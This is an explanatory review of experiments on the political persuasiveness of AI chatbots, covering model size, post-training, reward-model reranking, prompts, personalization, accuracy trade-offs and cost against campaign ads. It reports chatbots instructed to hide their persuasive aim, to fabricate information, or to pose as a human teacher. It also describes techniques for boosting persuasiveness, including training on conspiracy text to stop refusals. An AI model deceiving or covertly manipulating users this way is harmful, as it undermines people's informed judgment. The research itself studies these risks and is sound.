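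A short message also gives a capable model little room to use its abilities. Size might matter more in a conversation, where the model has to answer objections and remember what the other person has said. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined this question. More recent models have also done better against human campaign material. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that conversations with models released in 2025 changed opinions more than campaign advertisements did.

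## What makes conversations with chatbots persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that AI models were clearly more persuasive in conversation than in single messages. They also found that differences in how developers trained and instructed a model could affect its persuasiveness more than large differences in size.

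### Three experiments in Britain

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited British adults through Prolific for three preregistered experiments. Participants answered three questions about a political position on a 0–100 scale and explained their view. Most then chatted with one of 19 models, which was told to argue for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical, such as cats or working from home. Everyone then answered the three questions again. Unless stated otherwise, the effects below are in points on that scale.

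Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average political conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The experiments covered 707 positions, far more than earlier studies, so the averages depend little on any one issue. Ten came from YouGov polls. The researchers compiled the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from suggestions by GPT-4o, which they filtered by hand.

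The study reports 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people took part. The larger number is the sum of participants in the three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so it counts people again for each additional experiment they joined. The press release by Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, mentions "76,977 UK adults" without accounting for this repeat participation. There were over 91,000 conversations because the first experiment included two per person.

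Repeat participation does not bias the comparisons within an experiment, since the researchers assigned everyone at random each time. It may have made the effects in later experiments slightly smaller, because the researchers told participants after each experiment that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

Dropout was low, between 1.7% and 3.5%, but uneven. Of the people assigned to the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, 10.6% quit before the final questions, compared with 3.1% of the control group. When the researchers counted everyone who quit as having kept their original opinion, the main results barely changed.

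### Conversation against a single message

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.94 points further. A message by GPT-4.5, a newer and probably much larger model, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it another 3.60. The study reports these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

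The messages had about the same effect as those in the 24-model experiment, which averaged 5.77 points. That estimate therefore holds for single messages but is too low for chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller recent studies had not found such an advantage for conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The comparison doesn't show that chatbots were more persuasive because they could reply. Someone who takes seven turns with a chatbot probably reads far more than 200 words and spends longer on the subject, so a longer essay might close some of the gap. Unlike the models that wrote the messages, the chatbots also received instructions on how to persuade, but these added only about 0.3 points on average across all the strategies.

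### Model size and developers' training

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used to train it, which reflects both its number of parameters and the amount of training text. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

Ten of these were open models that the researchers had given identical post-training, using 100,000 ordinary conversations. A tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among these ten, so larger models were more persuasive even when post-training did not vary. The other seven, which had their developers' own post-training, showed no reliable trend. A tenfold increase added an estimated 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). Because there were so few of these models and their sizes were partly guesswork, this is weak evidence that size stops mattering in commercial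 chatbots, but it does show that size is a poor guide to which of them is most persuasive.

Even among the ten open models, most of the gain came at the lower end. The effect rose from 1.2 points for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 7.4 for Qwen1.5-32B, which used about 100 times as much computation. Llama 3.1 405B used almost 50 times as much again and reached 8.7. The comparison is rough because Llama and Qwen are different families, but the pattern resembles the flattening in the single-message data. The researchers kept a straight line because a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better. If the curve does flatten, their forecast that a model with 100 times the computation of the largest current ones would gain 3.2 points is too high.

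The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.09), a bigger difference than that forecast. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in scale and attribute the gap to post-training, which is plausible, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details. The newer version (11.8 points) was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably larger models.

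The experiment could not show what OpenAI had changed, or whether the company had intended to make the model more persuasive. A developer could make a chatbot more persuasive by accident, in an update meant to improve something else. Forecasts based only on the size of new models would miss such a change.

### Choosing among candidate replies

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion will have moved by the end. To build it, they took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, cut them off at different points, and trained GPT-4o to predict the outcome.

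During a live conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to each message from the participant. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This selection made the replies that participants saw more persuasive without changing the chatbot itself.

In the second experiment, this raised the effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75), from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, the 51% increase reported in the study's abstract. That put it about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 8.6 points in the same experiment.

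The other method was fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on selected examples. The researchers chose 9,270 conversations after which people's views had shifted more than their starting opinions and backgrounds would predict, and trained the Llama models to imitate them. This added only 0.26 points, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.69.

One possible explanation is that a person's views may shift more than expected for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote, so some of the "successful" conversations were probably ordinary. The reward model was also trained on the unsuccessful conversations, which could have helped it distinguish good replies from bad ones.

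In the press release, Hackenburg concludes that small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but fine-tuning alone took the 8-billion-parameter model only to 6.7 points. It matched GPT-4o with the help of the reward model, a version of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers. A laptop could run the small model, but not the whole system the researchers tested. To copy that system without OpenAI, a group would need its own reward model and probably thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. The study did not test whether a small reward model would work as well.

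The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves less to choose from. They also think their method could do better. All the drafts for a reply followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could never choose, for example, statistics over a story.

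*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive, and then fine-tuned it on the arguments from Anthropic's comparison of Claude models. Finally, they used preference optimization, which trained the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had shifted its reader's opinion more. The 835 participants in the United States, in groups of about 170, read texts on ten issues.

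Fine-tuning on Anthropic's arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations (of the changes in attitude, not of the attitudes themselves). Preference optimization added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These results conflict with the British ones less than they seem to. Preference optimization alters the model, while the reward model selects among finished replies, so one can fail where the other works. Dalmiere and colleagues also measured the benefit of fine-tuning against a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites. Some of the gain may have come from restoring that model's ability to write a normal argument, an ability the models in the British experiments already had.

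This study also deserves less weight because Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister it, which they call an oversight, and because their GPT-4 texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. The larger experiments consistently found that models of that class do change opinions, so something in this study's materials or measurement may have hidden the effect. Still, the two studies both found that training can make a small model more persuasive.

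### Facts and evidence

Each chatbot in the British experiments received one of eight prompts at random. The most effective prompt was to provide facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. Conversations with this prompt had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt to "be as persuasive as you can".

| Instruction to the chatbot | Effect compared with the basic prompt, all experiments | Fact-checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
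|---|---|---|
| Provide new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | (baseline) | 4.3 |
| Tell stories about people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | 2.4 |

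Campaigners and psychologists had developed several of the less effective strategies for people to use. These strategies may work better for a human canvasser, whose stories are real and whose interest in the listener may seem more sincere.

To find out why some prompts were more persuasive than others, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and on average each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later found the same association among human persuaders.

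Hackenburg and colleagues call information a key mechanism of AI persuasion, but they randomized prompts and models, not the claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more authoritative or keep it on the subject. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight prompts was 0.77, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were so few prompts.

The kind of claim seems to matter as well. In the third experiment, chatbots that stressed what other people think made about as many claims as those that argued like debaters, but were about 2 points less persuasive. They were also slightly less persuasive than chatbots with the basic prompt, which made a third as many claims. A poll result showing that most people support a policy is a checkable fact, but it may give someone little reason to support the policy.

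Extra claims also appear to bring diminishing returns. In the first experiment's second round of conversations, the information prompt added about 6 claims and 2.65 points compared with the basic prompt, or 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, it added about 17 claims and 2.81 points, or 0.16 per claim. The average of 0.30 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of an extra claim when a chatbot already makes many.

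Newer models may make more claims when they try to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the British experiments. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in those experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though the study did not compare models directly.

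The information prompt has not made all later models more persuasive. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave the same prompt to seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found no overall gain over a plain request to persuade. The information prompt made OpenAI's models much less persuasive. On a yes-or-no measure of support, GPT-5's effect was 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt and 11.0 with the information prompt, and GPT-4.1's fell from 17.1 to 12.7. Claude and Grok models did better with the information prompt, but in the first experiment their gains were under 1 percentage point, smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

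Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change, while urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had a strong one. GPT-5 urged action unusually often with the plain prompt, which may help explain why that prompt worked better. But a chatbot may propose a petition only after someone has started to agree, so the association doesn't show that such appeals persuade.

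Their experiments covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for undocumented immigrants, while the British study covered hundreds. The British result is therefore probably the better estimate of the average effect across political issues, at least for models of that generation. For newer models, the effect of asking for facts has to be measured separately for each one.

### The cost in accuracy

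Many of the claims were wrong. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and about 19% scored 50 or below. On the sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of the two fact-checkers' ratings.

Several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

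The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy depends on how a model is made more persuasive. Among the ten open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in computation raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations also raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, with no detectable change in persuasiveness. The press release nevertheless describes the trade-off as a general rule that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate.

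False claims could have caused the extra persuasion, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Anthropic had found that its most persuasive prompt allowed the model to make up facts. The false claims could also be a by-product, if a model that has to produce 20 facts in a conversation runs out of accurate ones.

The British experiments favour the second explanation. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. The deceptive version was an estimated 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.74 to 0.28). This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

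The researchers also compared conditions across all the experiments, adjusting for the total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less persuasive. This comparison covers a much wider range of accuracy than the deceptive prompt did, although the conditions also differed in other ways. If false claims are only a by-product, making chatbots more accurate would protect people from misinformation but might not reduce the chatbots' persuasiveness much.

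### All the methods together

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined the best model, prompt and training with personal information about the user. Personal information alone added only 0.43 points. Adding up the separate gains would have overstated the total because some overlap. For instance, the reward model did little for models that were already persuasive.

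The researchers used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination they had tested would be, each time from data that excluded the conversations in question. They then measured how far participants' views had moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Because the predictions came from separate data, this method avoids selecting conversations that went well by chance.

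The effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all the conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, and so had more room to move, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. Because the 15.9 estimate comes from only 500 conversations, it is probably uncertain by a point or two in either direction, but it still exceeds the maximum of about 12 points that researchers on the 24-model experiment had expected from single messages.

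These 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 fact-checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across the whole study, conversations averaged 5.6 such claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is an average of almost seven inaccurate claims in each of the 500 conversations, compared with about one per conversation overall.

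## Whether tailoring arguments to the person helps

Language models can write a different argument for every reader. Some people fear that a model with information about someone's age, politics or personality could find the argument most likely to work on that person. Campaigns have long aimed messages at narrow groups, a practice known as microtargeting, but people had to write each version. A language model can write one in seconds at almost no cost.

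Tailoring helps only if people differ in which arguments persuade them and the model can predict who will respond to which. Suppose argument A moves half the population by 8 points and the other half by 4, while argument B does the reverse. Sending either argument to everyone would move average opinion by 6 points. Perfect tailoring would raise that to 8, but a model that picks the better argument for 60% of people would raise it only to 6.4. If argument A were stronger for everyone, personal information would not help the model choose between the two.

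### Early evidence from advertisements

The first experiments with AI-written advertisements supported the fear that tailoring makes AI more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an extraverted person and one for a reserved person. Participants marked which of the two they found more effective and took a personality test. The more extraverted they were, the more they tended to favor the extraverted version, by 0.40 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extraversion. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 such effects were statistically significant.

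Only the last study compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. Matz and colleagues already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, based on that person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalized Rome advertisement rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared the two Rome advertisements that each participant saw, the difference in what people said they would pay was $58. The differences for sneakers were not significant.

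Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they suit a person's openness to experience. British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5. The researchers measured mismatch as the distance between a participant's openness and the level the advertisement suited. For real Facebook advertisements, each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in another. The drop was 0.03 points for versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness, and 0.01 for GPT-3's versions, which was not quite statistically significant.

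Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. Ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to opinion change, so the figure does not show how many people would change their minds.

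### Tailored against untailored messages

Larger experiments measured opinions directly and found little benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words as participants took the survey. Some people read a message tailored to their own attributes, such as age, race, gender and party. Others read one tailored to attributes they did not have, or the best message GPT-4 could write without personal data. The table gives each message type's effect on average support for the position, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

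| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong attributes | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than untailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the benefit of tailoring, which is consistent with a small gain but not a large one. Tailoring to more attributes did not clearly help either. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one.

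On China and NATO, GPT-4's tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than its untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on the reader, so a tailored message could leave it out. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or treated their members as stereotypes. In principle, personal information should never make a persuader worse, because the persuader can ignore it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar point and concludes that whether personalization can help is not the most useful question.

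Argyle, Busby and colleagues reached a similar result on two divisive American issues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or on political and social topics in schools (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message. Others read one based on their age, religion, income, occupation, party and other background facts, which GPT-4 was instructed not to mention openly. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which argued its case directly with one group and asked the other questions meant to help people persuade themselves.

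Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the attitude scale. Tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. When GPT-4o summarized the main argument of each text in a sentence, the summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. Argyle and colleagues consider this a strength of their design, because the groups differed in how GPT-4 presented its case and not in the quality of the arguments. But people fear that AI will find a different argument for each person, and the overlap means that GPT-4 mostly did not do that.

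The most precise estimate comes from the British chatbot experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tried three methods of personalization:

- In the first experiment, the researchers added the participant's initial opinion score and written explanation to the chatbot's instructions.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with the same information and nine further facts, including age, party, ideology and trust in AI.
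- In the second and third, they gave all of this information to the reward model that chose among the chatbot's draft replies.

Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and it never added more than 1 point. The 0.43-point gain is about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect and about a fifth of the gain from telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence.

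A gain of 0.43 points is too small for most experiments to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, an experiment needs about 19,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Argyle and colleagues had just over 300 people per group in each study and designed the experiment to detect differences of about 2 points. Their null result is therefore compatible with the British estimate.

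### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared tailored messages with different baselines. GPT-4's correctly tailored messages about NATO beat its wrongly tailored ones by 4.66 points but trailed its untailored ones by 2.75. A researcher who made only the first comparison would have concluded that tailoring works. Simchon and colleagues compared better matches with worse ones, as did Matz and colleagues in all but their last study. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that such results cannot show whether a good match makes a message stronger or a bad match makes it weaker.

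To isolate the effect of personalization, researchers have to give the same model the same persuasive task in the same format and randomize whether it receives the person's real data. The British experiments did this. Argyle and colleagues' two single-message groups come close, but GPT-4 had the background facts in both kinds of conversation, so those can't isolate the effect. The debate study also compared GPT-4 with and without personal facts, and after the correction, the estimated benefit of having them was not statistically significant.

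Tailoring also improves people's ratings of messages more than it improves other outcomes. In a preregistered study by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw one version of an iPhone advertisement and one version of a speech on climate action. They gave higher ratings to versions that matched their personality or politics, with standardized effects of 0.25 and 0.23. The effects on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician were 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was significant. Similarly, participants in a study by Hackenburg and Margetts were 4.3 percentage points more likely to think a message would suit someone somewhat like themselves if it was tailored, but tailored messages did not change opinions more than untailored ones.

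Researchers also disagree about which data to use. Teeny and Matz responded to Hackenburg and Margetts that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages, and that simple demographic facts were bound to achieve less than psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that the tailoring was slight and that other methods may work better. But they note that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike personality scores. The experiment is good evidence about what a campaign could have done with a voter file and GPT-4, but weaker evidence about what a model could do with a detailed psychological profile.

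Having personal data in advance may also help less in a conversation, because a chatbot can learn about the person as they talk. In the British experiments, even the chatbots without personal data could read participants' objections and respond to them, so the 0.43 points measure only what the data added to what the chatbots learned from the conversation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because tailoring did not clearly help in single messages either, where GPT-4 had no other way to learn about the reader.

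It is harder to tell whether the effects are small because tailoring itself is limited or because these models did it poorly. The best evidence for a limit comes from the reward model, which learned from thousands of measured changes of opinion instead of guessing from stereotypes. But it could not choose a different persuasion strategy for each person, which is where knowing the person should help most.

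### Longer use and richer data

Chatbots that remember their users could gather far more information about them than a survey does. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a survey that typically took 26 minutes, and a third's had no personal information.

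Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it rarely increased the chatbot's influence. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization. The difference was 0.35 SD for the group whose chatbot had memory and 0.41 SD for the group whose chatbot had a survey profile (SD here is the standard deviation of the variation the statistical model left unexplained). The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize probably put people off. The gap narrowed later, especially for the group with survey profiles.

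Some results suggest that memory could matter more over time. In a task after the last session, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted somewhat more of an AI's plausible suggestions than the group without personalization, but no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster over the five days. These results were exploratory and came from many comparisons, so they could be due to chance. The chatbot was also giving advice rather than trying to change anyone's view on an issue.

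Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tried to change views using richer data than age or party. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to either a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or no conversation. Participants had completed a questionnaire about their moral values, and the researchers instructed GPT-4o to appeal to the values that mattered most to each person. The conversations increased support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The size of the effect is uncertain because 12.2% of people assigned to the conversation quit, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

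The experiment had no group that talked to an untailored chatbot, so these effects cannot show that matching people's values helped. Crabtree and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by checking how well each conversation fitted the person's values. GPT-4o used both of a person's top two values in only 36% of conversations, and in about nine out of ten it emphasized fairness more than any other value. People for whom it used both became about 4.8 points warmer toward transgender people, on a 0–100 scale, than people for whom it used neither.

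That could mean matching works, or that the well-matched participants were easier to persuade on this subject anyway. GPT-4o appealed to fairness with nearly everyone, so the good matches were mostly people who already cared about fairness. The researchers adjusted for participants' values and ideology, which weakens the second explanation but cannot rule it out.

Better tailoring may depend on learning what has worked before. Argyle and colleagues describe how Tappin and colleagues (2023) pretested messages and used machine learning to select ones that worked better on particular groups. Hackenburg and Margetts cite the same study as evidence that microtargeting can have a significant advantage on some issues. *MERIT* (2026) applies a related idea to conversations about insurance. Its system records how well logical, emotional and other appeals have worked on each individual profile and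 uses that record in later sessions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies models that adapt their persuasion to physiological signals.

None of the experiments on opinion change gave a model months of someone's private chat history. Such a history could contain the person's worries, the sources they trust and the arguments that have changed their mind before, which may be much more useful for persuading them than their age or party. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to randomize whether the same chatbot could use the history, with many thousands of participants if the gain were as small as in the British experiments.

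## Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

Campaigns already pay to change people's minds, mostly with advertisements. A chatbot improves on advertisements only if it persuades more people or costs less. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude was about as persuasive as videos and advertisements. Newer models were later more persuasive than an advertisement in a direct comparison, but it is still unclear which method persuades more people per dollar.

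### Two experiments with Claude

The first experiment, in December 2024, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the teacher's video on in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The researchers based its instructions on training materials from earlier research on persuasive conversations, including door-to-door canvassing. They told it to listen, name the other person's emotions, keep each reply under 60 words and rebut common objections. Some participants talked to a chatbot that identified itself as an AI, and others to one presented as "Nicole", a teacher in El Paso.

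In the three-minute video, the teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose it because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study.

The main outcome was the average answer to three questions about immigrants' access to college funding, on a five-point scale. The chatbot had an effect of 0.363 points and the video 0.349, or about 9.1 and 8.7 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.60), and their effects were still similar in a survey five weeks later. Posing as a human did not change the chatbot's effect.

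Three minutes is long for political advertising, so the second experiment, in March 2025, used real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It tested a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on three issues with 5,267 participants. On the minimum wage, both the chatbot and the advertisement argued the conservative side, against an increase to $15 an hour. The table gives the effects on support for the position, measured as yes or no, in percentage points.

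| Position | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| No increase in the minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements had nearly equal effects on this measure. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements were 0.059 points more persuasive (P = 0.018), or about 1.5 points on a 0–100 scale. Most of that difference came from the restroom issue, the only one on which the two clearly differed.

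These comparisons are per person, not per minute. Participants could spend more than eight minutes with the chatbot, while the longest advertisement lasted one minute. The researchers also tested only one advertisement per issue, so the result depends partly on which one they picked.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost a real campaign for every voter it persuaded:

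cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ persuasive effect.

A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of the policy. The researchers also call this a vote, although they did not measure voting.

The cost estimates for both methods start from an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what remained after five weeks in the first experiment. The paper describes this as the effect on the tuition question, but its results table gives 6.9 points for the chatbot and 7.0 for the video on that question. Five is closer to the average across the three questions. Using 7 points instead would lower both costs by about the same proportion, so the same method would still look cheaper.

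To adjust the video's effect for real life, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of it would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One percent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one new supporter per 2,000 viewers. Campaign practitioners put the price of such advertisements at about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, so gaining one supporter would cost about $100.

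To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people sent the chatbot at least one message. Including about 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. Dividing that by an effect of 5 percentage points gives $74 per persuaded voter.

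A second set of Meta advertisements offered people $1 to have a conversation. In 59% of the chats, the person wrote nothing. The advertisements yielded 102 people who wrote at least one message, at a cost of $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded voter. The researchers calculated that a campaign could pay people on Prolific to chat for about $2.39 each, or $48 per persuaded voter.

The published version, in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, differs slightly from the preprint. According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), the published version gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, compared with $100 for traditional methods, and counts 5,150 participants in the first experiment instead of 5,198.

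Only 73 of the 102 people in the paid trial sent the chatbot two or more messages, while the typical survey participant sent four. Counting only those 73 people raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

### The assumption that decides the result

The estimate favours chatbots because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots keep 100% of their survey effect in real life, while advertisements keep 1%. They acknowledge both assumptions as limitations. The table shows how the advertising cost changes with the experts' other answers and with the highest price in Google's data, $8.10 per 1,000 views.

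| Share of the survey effect that advertisements keep | Cost at $50 per 1,000 views | Cost at $8.10 per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer, used in the study) | $100 | $16 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.27 |

At $50 per 1,000 views, advertisements are cheaper than even the Prolific conversations if they keep at least about 2.1% of their effect. The median expert expected them to keep nearly seven times that share. Google's figures would make advertisements cheaper even if they kept only 1%, but the $50 figure is probably more realistic because it comes from practitioners' experience in an election year.

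The researchers deliberately leaned toward overestimating the cost of advertising, so the $100 is better read as a pessimistic figure than as a best guess. They may also have counted some of the fading twice. The experts estimated the share of the immediate effect that would remain one day after viewing, but the researchers applied that share to an effect that had already faded for five weeks.

Chatbots probably do keep more of their effect than advertisements. Someone who answers a chatbot has at least read part of what it wrote, whereas a video may play with no one watching. But assuming that chatbots keep 100% is generous. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta. If chatbots also kept only 14%, persuading one voter would cost from about $340 to more than $500.

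The researchers still judged advertising easier to scale, because few people were available to talk to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so paying all of them to chat would produce about 5,500 new supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people.

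Their own totals support this judgment less clearly than it might seem. If advertisements keep 1% of their effect, as assumed, a month on YouTube would yield 21,000 new supporters. Showing the Meta invitation to 130 million adults would yield 57,000. The YouTube total exceeds the Meta total only if advertisements keep more than about 2.7% of their effect. At the median answer of 14%, the YouTube total would be 294,000.

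The Meta total is also optimistic because it assumes that half of all American adults would respond to a campaign's advertisements as often as the first 8,253 people responded to a university's. Chen and colleagues note that universities tend to get higher response rates in survey recruitment. Advertising is therefore probably easier to scale, but that conclusion depends on a less pessimistic view of advertising than the $100 figure does.

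### Newer models

Three of the six researchers repeated the comparison with newer models. Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of seven models had two experiments, but only the first, with 12,988 participants in August 2025, included an advertisement. The chatbots argued for in-state tuition or against the higher minimum wage. The effects are again in percentage points on a yes-or-no measure.

| Persuader | In-state tuition | Minimum wage |
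|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average of the four models | 20.3 | 13.6 |
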